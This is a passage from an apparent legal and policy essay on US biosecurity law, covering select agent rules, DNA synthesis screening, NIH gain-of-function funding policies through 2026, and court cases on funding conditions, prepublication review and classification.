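The university may give access only to people who need to handle the virus, and must send their names to the government for background checks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searches criminal, immigration and national security databases for signs that any of them is a restricted person. It also checks whether an agency reasonably suspects any of them of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, in which case HHS can limit or refuse their access. A clearance lasts three years.

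At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held clearances. The checks that year identified 18 restricted persons, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of a criminal conviction. Four people appealed and none succeeded. The small number of refusals could mean that the checks deter unsuitable people from applying, or that hardly any unsuitable people wanted to work in these laboratories anyway.

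The university also needs safety and security plans that match the risk. About half of all registered institutions (119) hold Tier 1 agents and must meet the stricter standards. Most registered institutions (181) are approved to work in laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, and eight at the highest. Inspections can be unannounced. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days.

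If the microbiologist wants to add a laboratory room or change the aims of the work, the university must amend its registration. In 2024 officials approved 126 new work objectives and 551 changes to existing objectives or their attachments. Three kinds of "restricted experiments" need special permission in advance: giving a listed pathogen resistance to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control, making DNA that codes for an extremely lethal toxin, and combining genes from the viruses behind SARS and Covid-19. Possessing the product of such an experiment also requires approval. The program received two requests in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

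Neither the microbiologist's plan to test whether the virus can escape a vaccine nor an experiment to make a virus spread more easily falls into any of these groups. The university would need a registered laboratory and an approved description of the work, but the select agent rules do not single out the experiment for its dangerous result. The rules mainly control who may possess a known pathogen, while the agencies that fund research make most of the judgements about what to discover.

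Shipping the virus to a colleague requires approval too, and the recipient must be registered. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024. Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories are exempt because they cannot know in advance what a patient's sample contains. When they find a select agent, they must report it and then either destroy it, send it to a registered laboratory, or register themselves.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or accidental release at once. In 2024 they reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory later found the missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. Laboratories also made 273 reports of releases, a term that includes needlesticks and bites from infected animals. Most of these reports came from unregistered laboratories handling patients' samples, and nobody fell ill from the releases.

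A university that breaks the rules can face a civil fine of up to $500,000, and an individual can face one of up to $250,000, with heavier penalties for criminal violations.

| Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Possessing any biological agent for use as a weapon | Life |
| Possessing any biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | 10 years |
| Possessing a select agent as a restricted person | 10 years |
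| Possessing a select agent without registration | 5 years |
| Sending a select agent to someone the sender has reason to believe is unregistered | 5 years |

For most laboratories the more realistic threat is losing their registration, which would end the work, but the program seldom withdraws one. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one institution for investigation over its inventory and records, and placed one institution on a voluntary plan to correct its failings. It also reported 14 security matters to the FBI, including the nine losses, a trespasser and a suspected phishing email.

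### What the rules do about words

The microbiologist can publish the results without showing them to anyone in the program. The statute's duties apply to people who possess, use or transfer listed agents, and cover registration, access, security, inspection, and reports of thefts and releases. The statute does not mention authors, manuscripts or journals, and the crimes in the table do not depend on what anybody writes. Federal officials approve hundreds of descriptions of planned select agent work each year, but the statute does not require scientists to send them the resulting papers.

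The statute's one secrecy rule applies to federal agencies. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records. The 2002 Act exempts the national database of registrations, reports of thefts and releases, and records that would reveal which laboratory holds which agent or how particular sites are secured. Congress backdated the exemption to 1996 to cover the earlier transfer records too. Agencies cannot use it to withhold information from Congress.

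A dispute in Hawaii shows how narrow the exemption is. In 2014 news reports revealed that CDC inspectors had found widespread violations at a University of Hawaii laboratory. A local watchdog group asked for the inspection report and for the letter in which the CDC demanded reasons not to suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration. The CDC first refused, then released copies with the violations and the university's name blacked out. By then the university's own website gave the laboratory's location and named the agents its researchers studied, including Ebola virus. The university broke no rule, because the exemption restricts only the agency.

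In *Civil Beat Law Ctr. v. CDC* (Berzon, 2019), a federal appeals court held that the CDC can withhold an inspected laboratory's name only after deciding, case by case, that releasing it would endanger the public. The court found that the CDC had not justified its blanket refusal. It also wrote that the name blacked out of a CDC letter seemed "rather trivial" by that stage, and the CDC had sent someone else an uncensored copy in 2015. The government therefore has to give reasons even for keeping its own records about anthrax and Ebola laboratories secret.

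Congress may have left publication alone because it did not want to obstruct research, a motive that has little to do with free speech. The 1990 law states that it is not "intended to restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development". In 1996 Congress wrote that people with legitimate aims should continue to have access to dangerous agents, and the 2002 Act requires the rules to allow for their "appropriate availability" for research and education. Lawmakers with this concern might have chosen not to restrict publication even if the courts would have allowed it. However, these passages concern access to pathogens, and none of them shows that anyone in Congress considered a publication mandate and rejected it.

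### Effects on safety and on research

The program's record looks good, with no confirmed thefts from registered institutions between 2003 and 2023. It received almost 3,600 reports of releases in that period, but only three of the exposures led to illness, and none of the illnesses spread to anyone else. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the rules, because nobody collected comparable figures before 2003 and thefts of dangerous pathogens were presumably rare then too.

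The number of registered institutions has fallen by more than half, from 521 at the end of 2003 to 327 ten years later and 230 at the end of 2024. Over the same period, the number of cleared people rose from about 7,600 to 8,900, so the average institution now has about 39 cleared people, up from 15. This probably improves security, since there are fewer sites to guard, but it may also mean that smaller laboratories withdrew because compliance cost too much. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which doesn't rule out cost as a reason. Some others presumably no longer had to register after the list of agents was shortened in 2012.

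The government recognized early that the rules could burden research. The 2002 Act required HHS to phase them in so as to minimize disruption to ongoing research. Eight years later, in the order that created Tier 1, the president acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". He attributed these burdens partly to poor coordination among agencies, which had their own security practices and inspections, and ordered the agencies to harmonize them.

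In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2010, M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the damage from the laws of 2001 and 2002. They compared published research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after the laws. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to each field, and used joint authorship to trace which organizations worked together.

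By most of these measures, research grew after 2002. More scientists entered the two fields, they published more papers, and the networks of collaborating organizations expanded. These figures give little support to the fear that the laws would drive everyone away from anthrax research.

Researchers published an average of 17 papers on anthrax per $1 million of funding before 2002 and only three afterwards, Casman told The Scientist in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The study estimated that the cost per paper for select agent research in general had risen roughly two- to five-fold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act have measurable impacts on scientific research*, which also says that the laws restricted international collaboration.

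The laws cannot account for all of that rise. The letters that prompted them also led to a large increase in federal money for biodefence. If funding for a field grows tenfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by four-fifths even if no rule has changed. New money also pays for buildings that take years to produce results, and for vaccine development that may never lead to a journal article. Background checks, inspections and locked freezers certainly add costs, but the drop from 17 to three does not measure them. Two pathogens are also a small sample of the list.

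Still, the study suggests that rules on possessing pathogens can reduce how much scientists publish without restricting any article, because compliance takes some of the money and time that would have gone into experiments. Courts would be far less likely to object to this than to censorship.

### A pathogen built from its sequence

Registration works best when every dangerous sample comes from one that somebody already holds, and less well when a person can order the DNA from a company using a pathogen's complete published genetic sequence. This has been a practical concern since at least 2005, when scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus using genetic fragments from people it had killed. Nobody could have registered that virus in 2002 because no laboratory had it. The select agent list now includes it, along with certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses.

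The regulations address part of the problem by treating some genetic material as a select agent in its own right. DNA or RNA counts if it can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and so does engineered DNA that can produce the working form of a listed toxin. In 2024, the select agent that laboratories most often reported finding to the CDC was genetic material from Eastern equine encephalitis virus. They reported it 338 times, mostly in samples from animals and the insects that carry the virus.

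These rules don't cover a sequence stored on a computer. The duty to register begins only when someone has physical material that could yield the pathogen, which is late if the person means harm. The threat of losing a registration restrains universities but not people who never intended to apply for one.

Congress went further for smallpox. A 2004 law makes it a crime to produce, engineer, synthesize or possess the virus without authority from HHS, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition of the virus includes any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85 per cent of that virus's gene sequence. Congress did not, however, restrict the published genome. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the federal panel that later advised on the bird flu papers, recommended repealing the law because it considered the percentage arbitrary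 and the wording open to several interpretations.

In *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), the National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined whether the government could define every select agent by its genetic sequence. The most ambitious approach would be to predict from a new sequence whether the organism would be dangerous, and regulate it accordingly. The committee concluded that this was not feasible and would not be in the foreseeable future, because how dangerous a pathogen is depends on many genes working together and on the host it infects.

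The committee thought a more modest system was possible, in which regulators could compare a sequence with those of listed agents and their harmless relatives and decide which group it belonged to. This would give laboratories and DNA companies a clearer boundary than a list of names, but would miss a danger that resembled nothing on the list. For worrying sequences outside the list, the committee suggested a "yellow flag" that would prompt a closer look without making possession a crime.

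Most people who want to build a virus from its sequence have to buy DNA, so the companies that sell it are an obvious place to screen orders. A company that screens compares each requested sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and it can refuse the order. When HHS issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, many of the larger companies were already screening, but a company that ignored the guidance saved the cost of the checks.

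In April 2024 the White House tried to make screening less voluntary by attaching it to research funding. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* called for federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that screened their orders and customers. It also applied to makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories synthesize their own. The framework put pressure on companies through their customers, but it did not forbid them to sell DNA without screening to buyers who had no federal funding.

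The May 2025 executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version, leaving companies and laboratories unsure what the government would expect of them.

A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules for companies that supply synthetic DNA, whoever their customers are. It would regulate DNA orders roughly as the 1996 Act regulated vials sent by mail. Like that Act, it would control sales but not material people already have. It also could not bind a foreign company that sells only abroad.

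Neither the framework nor the bill would withdraw published genomes from public access. Screening depends on them, because a company can recognize a dangerous sequence only if someone has already recorded it.

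## Funding conditions and how near they come to publication

The select agent laws apply to anyone who holds a listed pathogen. Federal research money comes with further rules that apply only to those who accept it, and agencies can write these rules without a new law from Congress. The first such rules for genetic engineering, issued in 1976, dealt with laboratory safety. The newest, issued in July 2026, also include duties about what scientists and universities disclose.

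### How a grant term binds

Suppose the microbiologist asks NIH to pay for testing whether the farm animal virus could escape its vaccine. If NIH agrees, the university is normally the legal recipient of the grant. NIH sends it a notice of award with the terms attached, and the university accepts them by drawing on the money. The terms then bind the university, even on subjects that no statute mentions.

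A university official may also have to certify in writing that the university complies. This makes enforcement easier, because the government can act on a false certificate without proving that any experiment was dangerous. The university does most of the daily oversight itself. Its committees approve experiments and its staff report accidents, while the agency reads progress reports.

If a university breaks a grant term, the agency can withhold payments, suspend or end the grant, and sometimes bar the university from new ones. A large university may hold hundreds of federal grants, so it has reason to take a term seriously even when the project is small. From March to June 2025, NIH cancelled over 2,500 grants and withdrew at least $3.2 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*, although judges ordered some of the cuts reversed.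 Most of the cuts reflected new federal priorities rather than broken terms, but they showed how quickly an agency can stop funding. In November 2026, the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) and 70 other organizations asked Congress to block a proposed regulation on federal grants, which AIBS (2026) presents as a threat of political interference at NIH.

Grant terms don't bind research that the government doesn't fund. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service estimated that the federal government funded about 53 per cent of basic research in the United States and 39 per cent of applied research. Some terms, however, apply to the whole institution and not just the funded project.

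### From recombinant DNA to pandemic pathogens

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Worried about what they might create, they agreed to pause some experiments, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California settled on precautions for the rest. NIH based its 1976 rules on that agreement.

Although NIH called the rules guidelines, they bind the institutions it supports as "a term and condition of award" (NIH 2026). Each institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH and report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures. Later policies kept this arrangement, in which the government funds the work and sets the conditions, and a local committee does most of the checking. The 1976 rules addressed the danger of organisms escaping from a laboratory, which a paper describing the work did not pose.

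The 2012 policy on dual-use research, which followed the dispute over the bird flu papers, added a requirement that agencies consider whether open access to a project's results created a risk, as well as whether its methods did. NIH examined 381 projects by outside scientists and 404 by its own staff. It judged ten to be of concern, all by outside scientists: seven on influenza and one each on the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. NIH's own laboratories may have been doing less dangerous work, or the reviewers may have been more lenient with colleagues, but the published figures don't show which.

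For each project of concern, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The agency could write the plan into a new grant. For a grant already running, it could amend the terms or ask the researchers to follow the plan voluntarily. If no plan was good enough, the policy allowed the agency to classify the research, end the funding, or ask the researchers to remove details from their paper.

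None of the three measures let the agency order scientists to withhold an unclassified paper. Redaction needed the authors' consent. Classification moved the work into the separate legal system for official secrets. Ending the grant was a strong threat before the experiment but a weak one afterwards, since the authors would still have their manuscript and would no longer be bound by the grant's conditions. They might still cooperate in the hope of future grants.

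Two more measures followed the laboratory accidents of 2014, which, according to the White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, prompted the government to strengthen biosafety and biosecurity. In September the government issued a policy that made universities responsible for identifying and overseeing research of concern. The funding pause on certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments began a month later and lasted until December 2017. NIH then began accepting such proposals again, with an extra review before the final funding decision, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

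By then researchers faced two overlapping systems, one for dual-use research and one for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy merged them, sorted research into two categories, and required department-level review for the more dangerous one. The government's implementation guidance included recommendations on communicating findings responsibly. In May 2025, before the policy took effect, Executive Order 14292 superseded it.

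### The suspension of 2025

The order directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready. NIH did so in June 2025 through a notice that took effect immediately. According to the University of Maine's summary, NIH would terminate support for such projects by foreign institutions in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. The notice even covered unfunded collaborations. Scientists had until June 30, less than two weeks, to report any affected work that NIH had not already found, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*.

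The 2014 pause named three groups of viruses. The 2025 suspension applied to any infectious agent or toxin that research might make more harmful or more transmissible, which included work that few people associate with pandemics. About half of some 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) in the Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网).

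### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's replacement policy, dated July 20, 2026, abandons the list of 15 pathogens and toxins. It covers any biological agent and withholds federal money from research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
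2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The ban applies to work with an outcome on the list only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or losses to agriculture. Under a footnote, officials are to weigh the possible harm against the benefits of work that contributes to medicines and vaccines. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on a judgement about each project. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) nevertheless presents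 it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The microbiologist's plan to test whether the virus can escape its vaccine could easily fall under the second outcome, which would make it ineligible for federal money. The microbiologist must decide before applying whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could turn into it, and attest to the answer in writing. Research that could turn into it is called "potential" dangerous research, and the government may still fund it after outside review. The project belongs in this group if experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but it is barred from federal funding if there is a "substantial risk" of the same outcome. The policy attaches no number to either phrase.

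If the microbiologist reports a potential danger, a university committee of at least five scientists helps write a first analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful. If the agency wants to fund the project, the committee and the microbiologist write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, and the agency sends both to a new independent review body.

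The government is to set up one such body for all its agencies. Its members will include scientists and people from law enforcement, national security and ethics, and intelligence agencies will be able to contribute information. The body is formally advisory. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, and the agency then makes the final decision. The body cannot approve dangerous research on condition that the laboratory takes precautions. It has to establish that the experiment, with any changes, falls outside the ban. The microbiologist could not get approval by promising better locks, but might get it by replacing the virus with a harmless relative.

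Once the project is running, the university committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work seems like it may have crossed into the banned category, the microbiologist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists reported no danger. These audits matter because most proposals reach the body only if a scientist, a university or an agency flags them.

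Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, which is a heavier penalty than in the earlier policies. The government may also treat one employee's violation as a violation by the university. A scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result risks the same penalties.

The policy also tells agencies to use the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an innocent mistake. A colleague who knows of the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

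The falsehood also has to be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. Under the policy, every life-science award should include the recipient's agreement that compliance is material. This clause will help the government but may not be enough to prove materiality, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that whether a requirement is material does not depend solely on how the government labels it. Even so, a careful university will probably report doubtful cases and drop some experiments that the policy allows.

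### Where the policy touches communication

The U.S. Government states in an official summary that the policy "is not intended to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish" research. The policy has five provisions that concern communication.

| Provision | Who it applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when assessing a proposal | Scientists applying for federal money | Required |
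| Follow a risk plan, which may include telling publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript | Scientists whose projects went through outside review | Required once it is a term of the grant |
| Describe precautions and review status in a cover letter, if the journal tells authors to identify such research | Scientists and their co-authors | Required |
| Avoid public release of information that compromises national security or the security of research | Universities and other research institutions | Required |
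| Set up review procedures for manuscripts on potentially dangerous research | Journals | Advice only |

The wording on journals is the mildest. Publication outlets "should consider establishing review procedures", and editors "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review. A journal that ignores this loses nothing, because it does not receive the grant. It can still publish a paper that breaks the terms of the author's grant, although the author and the university might then lose their funding.

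A duty to tell publishers in advance comes closer to controlling publication. It gives an editor time to arrange a security review, and it may alert the funding agency if the agency is following the project. It gives no one in government the power to forbid the paper. But the policy also allows a plan to contain "other information sharing management", which is broad enough to cover showing the agency a draft or leaving out a method. How close the policy comes to prepublication review will depend on what officials write into individual plans.

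The sentence on public release is the most likely to cause trouble. It applies to every institution the policy covers and does not depend on a risk plan. It appears in a passage about the institution's own oversight, so it may mean only that a university should not post its security arrangements or its committee's files online. But an official could read it more broadly, as a duty not to release a paper that compromises national security. The policy does not explain how a university would know whether a paper does so.

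The "negative societal consequences" that trigger the ban can also include an "information hazard", a danger that comes from people knowing something. The government may therefore refuse to fund a safe experiment because of what readers might do with the results. Ram considered laws that forbid research for this kind of reason presumptively unconstitutional. A refusal to fund the research is much easier to defend, because nobody has a constitutional right to a grant.

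### Gaps and unfinished rules

The ban applies only to federal funding. But the policy warns institutions with no federal money that failing to adopt equivalent oversight may affect their eligibility for it later. That will worry a small company hoping for a government contract, but not one that never plans to apply.

The ban exempts work done entirely on a computer, including building models and software and using them to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory with federal money. An interagency group will monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, which Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with an outright ban. Federal control of a design produced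 by software therefore begins where it does under the select agent rules, when the text becomes physical material.

The July document left many details to the agencies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, gave agencies until mid-October (90 days) to create the review body and until mid-November (120 days) to publish guidance. Projects that NIH has flagged remain paused until both the review body and the guidance exist. Universities have until mid-January 2027 (180 days) to form their committees. The 2025 suspension has therefore lasted well over a year for some laboratories, without any finding that their work was dangerous.

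NIH is also replacing the 1976 rules. In August it published a draft that would extend them from genetically modified material to other biohazards, including natural agents that cause disease in humans. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set a deadline of October 19 for scientists and universities to respond. Each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. Compliance would still be a term of the funding award.

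### Whether the government can buy silence

If Congress cannot require everyone to get permission before publishing, an agency might ask scientists to promise to do so in return for a grant. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine limits such bargains. Under it, the government cannot always make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it has no duty to offer the benefit.

The funding condition that came closest to controlling publication was proposed for research on an artificial heart. In 1989 an NIH institute offered two institutions about $1.5 million each for five years of work on the device. Under the proposed terms, a researcher had to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contract official objected, the researcher could file a claim, which the official had another 60 days to decide. Only a lawsuit could overturn that decision. The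 clause covered findings that might lead to wrong conclusions and threaten public health, or have "adverse effects" on the agency.

Philip Oyer, a heart surgeon at Stanford, applied for the contract. Stanford objected to the clause, and when negotiations failed, the institute gave the contract to Saint Louis University, which apparently did not object. Stanford sued. In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (Greene, 1991), a federal district judge held that the clause was an unlawful prior restraint and ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without it.

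The government conceded that it could not have imposed the clause on scientists it did not fund, but it relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few months earlier. The Court had upheld a rule that stopped staff in federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. It reasoned that the government may insist that its money goes only to the activities it chose to fund. Staff could still discuss abortion in programs that did not use the money.

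Greene gave two reasons why *Rust* did not help the government. First, the clause bound the researchers wherever they were and whoever paid for their time. A clinic doctor could discuss abortion after work, but Oyer could not discuss the project's preliminary results anywhere without permission. Second, the Supreme Court had said that free expression is so important at universities that conditions on funding there must not be vague or too broad. Greene thought the clause was both vague and too broad. It did not explain when a finding counted as validated, or how likely a threat to public health had to be, so a cautious scientist would have published nothing without approval.

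The second reason is stronger. The government could reply to the first that a project's results are part of the project. It was paying for data about an artificial heart, and it might have argued that a rule on releasing the data defined what it was buying. Greene answered that researchers would then never be able to speak freely about their own work. Another judge could disagree, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts.

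A security clause for biology would be easier to defend than the Stanford clause in one respect and harder in another. Preventing a pandemic is a weightier aim than preventing misunderstanding of early heart data. But a security clause would withhold findings because they were right, possibly permanently, whereas the Stanford clause delayed findings because they might be wrong and could be checked first. Whether a security clause was vague would depend on its drafting. A term limited to named pathogens and methods would avoid most of Greene's questions, while one that repeated "significant negative societal consequences" would raise them all again.

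Greene sided with the government on one point, rejecting Stanford's argument that no statute allowed the clause. He found that the agency's general power to make contracts was enough. In the Pentagon Papers case, the lack of a statute had led some justices to vote against the government. An agency that attaches a condition to funding therefore faces one fewer legal obstacle than a president who tries to censor a journal.

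### Later Supreme Court cases

In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the arguments that federally funded legal aid lawyers could make for their clients. The Court described *Rust* as a case in which the government was using doctors to deliver its own message. That makes *Rust* harder to apply to research grants, because a scientific paper reports its author's findings and readers don't take it as a statement by NIH.

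*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned a law under which groups that received federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that this violated the First Amendment. The government may set conditions that define the activities it pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. The Court admitted that this line can be hard to draw, because the government can always describe a program so that the condition seems to be part of it.

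Under this test, both sides of the Stanford dispute have an argument. The government would describe its program as "research with secure handling of sensitive results" and say that review is part of what it is paying for. The university would reply that the paid work is complete before the scientist writes for a journal, so the article is the scientist's own speech. A condition that also covered the scientist's privately funded papers would almost certainly fail, because those papers are outside the program however the government describes it.

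In 2020, in a second decision in the same dispute, the Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. One of the two bird flu projects took place in the Netherlands with NIH money. If NIH required a Dutch laboratory to submit its manuscripts, the laboratory would have little chance of challenging the requirement in an American court, though an American co-author or journal might still have a claim. The First Amendment therefore limits funding conditions least for foreign grantees, although they can often find money elsewhere.

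In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), known as FAIR, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that denied federal funds to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The law schools objected to the ban on openly gay people in the armed forces and argued that helping recruiters forced them to express a message. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required access directly, so it could also require access as a condition of funding, and that the law regulated what schools did rather than what they said.

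The reasoning in FAIR supports most of the biosafety terms. Congress could order every laboratory in the country to use a containment cabinet or report an accident, so an agency can require the same as a condition of a grant. The reasoning does not support requiring grantees to get papers approved, because the government conceded in 1991 that it could not impose that duty directly.

Recent disputes have been about the government's power to cut off funding. In September 2025 Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, held that the government had violated the First Amendment by cutting off more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard after the university rejected demands about its governance, hiring and admissions. The government appealed. The ruling supports the view that the government may not use research grants to punish a university for its speech, but the demands had little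 to do with the research, whereas a security clause would be about the funded results.

A Supreme Court order of August 2025 may matter more in practice. The justices voted five to four to let NIH keep terminating hundreds of grants while litigation continued. The deciding view was that suits over terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money, but that district courts can still hear challenges to the policy behind the terminations. Judge Burroughs concluded that she could nevertheless hear Harvard's free speech claims. If higher courts disagree with her, a university that loses a grant over a publication clause may find it harder to get an order like Stanford's.

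None of these decisions settles whether an agency may require a security review of unclassified results from a project it pays for. An agency can almost certainly refuse to fund an experiment or set containment terms for one it funds. A duty to notify a publisher is probably defensible, since no official can use it to stop the paper. A duty to get an official's approval before publishing is in serious doubt after the Stanford case, at least for an American university, and a broad or vague version would probably fail. A court might uphold a narrow version if it covered only specified methods, the university accepted it before the work began, and the official had to decide by a short deadline.

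### Why such clauses are rare in university biology

Lawsuits like Stanford's are uncommon because universities usually negotiate first and can turn the money down. Stanford's *Openness in Research* bars the university, with some exceptions, from accepting a grant that restrains it from disclosing the results. Other universities have similar rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of prepublication review warn that fewer scientists would compete for the money, which could lower the quality of the research.

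Federal agencies have still often tried to include such clauses in individual contracts. COGR's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a survey from 2007 and 2008 for an association of research universities, identified the Defense Department as the largest source of "troublesome clauses". One of the department's standard clauses requires contractors to get approval before releasing even unclassified information about the work. An earlier survey had recommended keeping that clause out of contracts for university research. Some universities have presumably agreed to restrictions on publication, as Saint Louis University did.

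Agreeing to a review can also bring a project under export controls. Ordinary university research is exempt from these controls because scientists publish it freely. If a grant requires the government to review papers for security reasons, the work no longer qualifies for that exemption, and a foreign student in the laboratory may need an export licence to take part, even if the requirement was intended for only one paper.

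## Classification and export control: the publication controls that exist

Security clauses in grants worry universities partly because of the laws on classification and export control. The federal government can classify information, and it can require a licence before certain technical information is shared with a foreigner, even one who works in the same laboratory. Either power can stop a scientist from publishing, and violations can lead to prison. It is therefore true that the United States does not control scientific publication only when the work is unclassified and its authors are free to publish it.

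### Who can make research secret

Most classification rests on executive orders. Under *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama issued in 2009, agency heads and other designated officials may classify information if they expect its disclosure to damage national security and can describe the damage. Information is classified as "secret" if the expected damage is serious and "top secret" if it is exceptionally grave.

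Biological information can qualify, since the order covers weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters that relate to national security. In December 2001, while investigators were still looking for the sender of the anthrax letters, President Bush gave the secretary of HHS the power to classify information as secret. The letters therefore led to wider control of information, but only of information the government already had some claim to.

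Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. This gives biologists limited protection, because a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine could easily have such a relation. A stronger protection is that the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it. It therefore cannot classify a manuscript from a privately funded laboratory.

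Research on a federal grant is a harder case. Kraemer and Gostin describe a 1980 Supreme Court decision that data from an NIH-funded study were not government records because the researchers had kept the data. The decision concerned the Freedom of Information Act rather than secrecy, but it suggests that the government does not own results merely because it paid for them.

Scientific discoveries, including those in biology, start out public unless an official with the necessary authority classifies them. The major exception is nuclear weapons research, which under the Atomic Energy Act is "born classified, regardless of source", as Gorman writes in *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy*.

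### People who have promised secrecy

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the agency's last days in Vietnam. He had signed an agreement not to publish anything about the CIA without its approval, which he did not seek. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled against him 6–3 and made him hand over his profits. The Court treated the agreement as a reasonable way to protect secrets, since an author may not recognize which harmless-looking details would help a foreign intelligence service.

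The decision gives the government far more power over insiders than it had over the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case. Snepp had to submit his manuscript even though it contained no secrets, while the newspapers could print a classified history. Kraemer and Gostin similarly conclude that a researcher who learns secrets through a security clearance must keep them, even after leaving the job, but a publisher who obtains them lawfully may print them.

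Snepp's case does not justify the clause that Stanford refused. Snepp learned the CIA's secrets because the agency trusted him with them, whereas the heart researchers would have needed permission to discuss their own findings. A biologist who takes a clearance to work on biodefence at an Army laboratory is in Snepp's position, unlike one who accepts an ordinary NIH grant.

If officials classified the microbiologist's finished paper on the farm animal virus, they could restrict access to the agency's copy. But the microbiologist has signed no secrecy agreement, and co-authors and foreign reviewers may already have the text. To stop publication, the government would probably need a court order, and it would face the same presumption against prior restraint as in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

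Even if the author agrees to leave out the sensitive details, a member of the public might obtain them through a Freedom of Information Act request to an agency that holds a full copy of the paper. Kraemer and Gostin concluded that agencies would have to classify sensitive biological results to be sure of withholding them. They also warned that officials often classify too much and that their decisions are hard to challenge.

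### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the former Cornell president Dale Corson, found in 1982 that technology had leaked by many routes and that open scientific communication was a minor one. In September 1985, President Reagan responded by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

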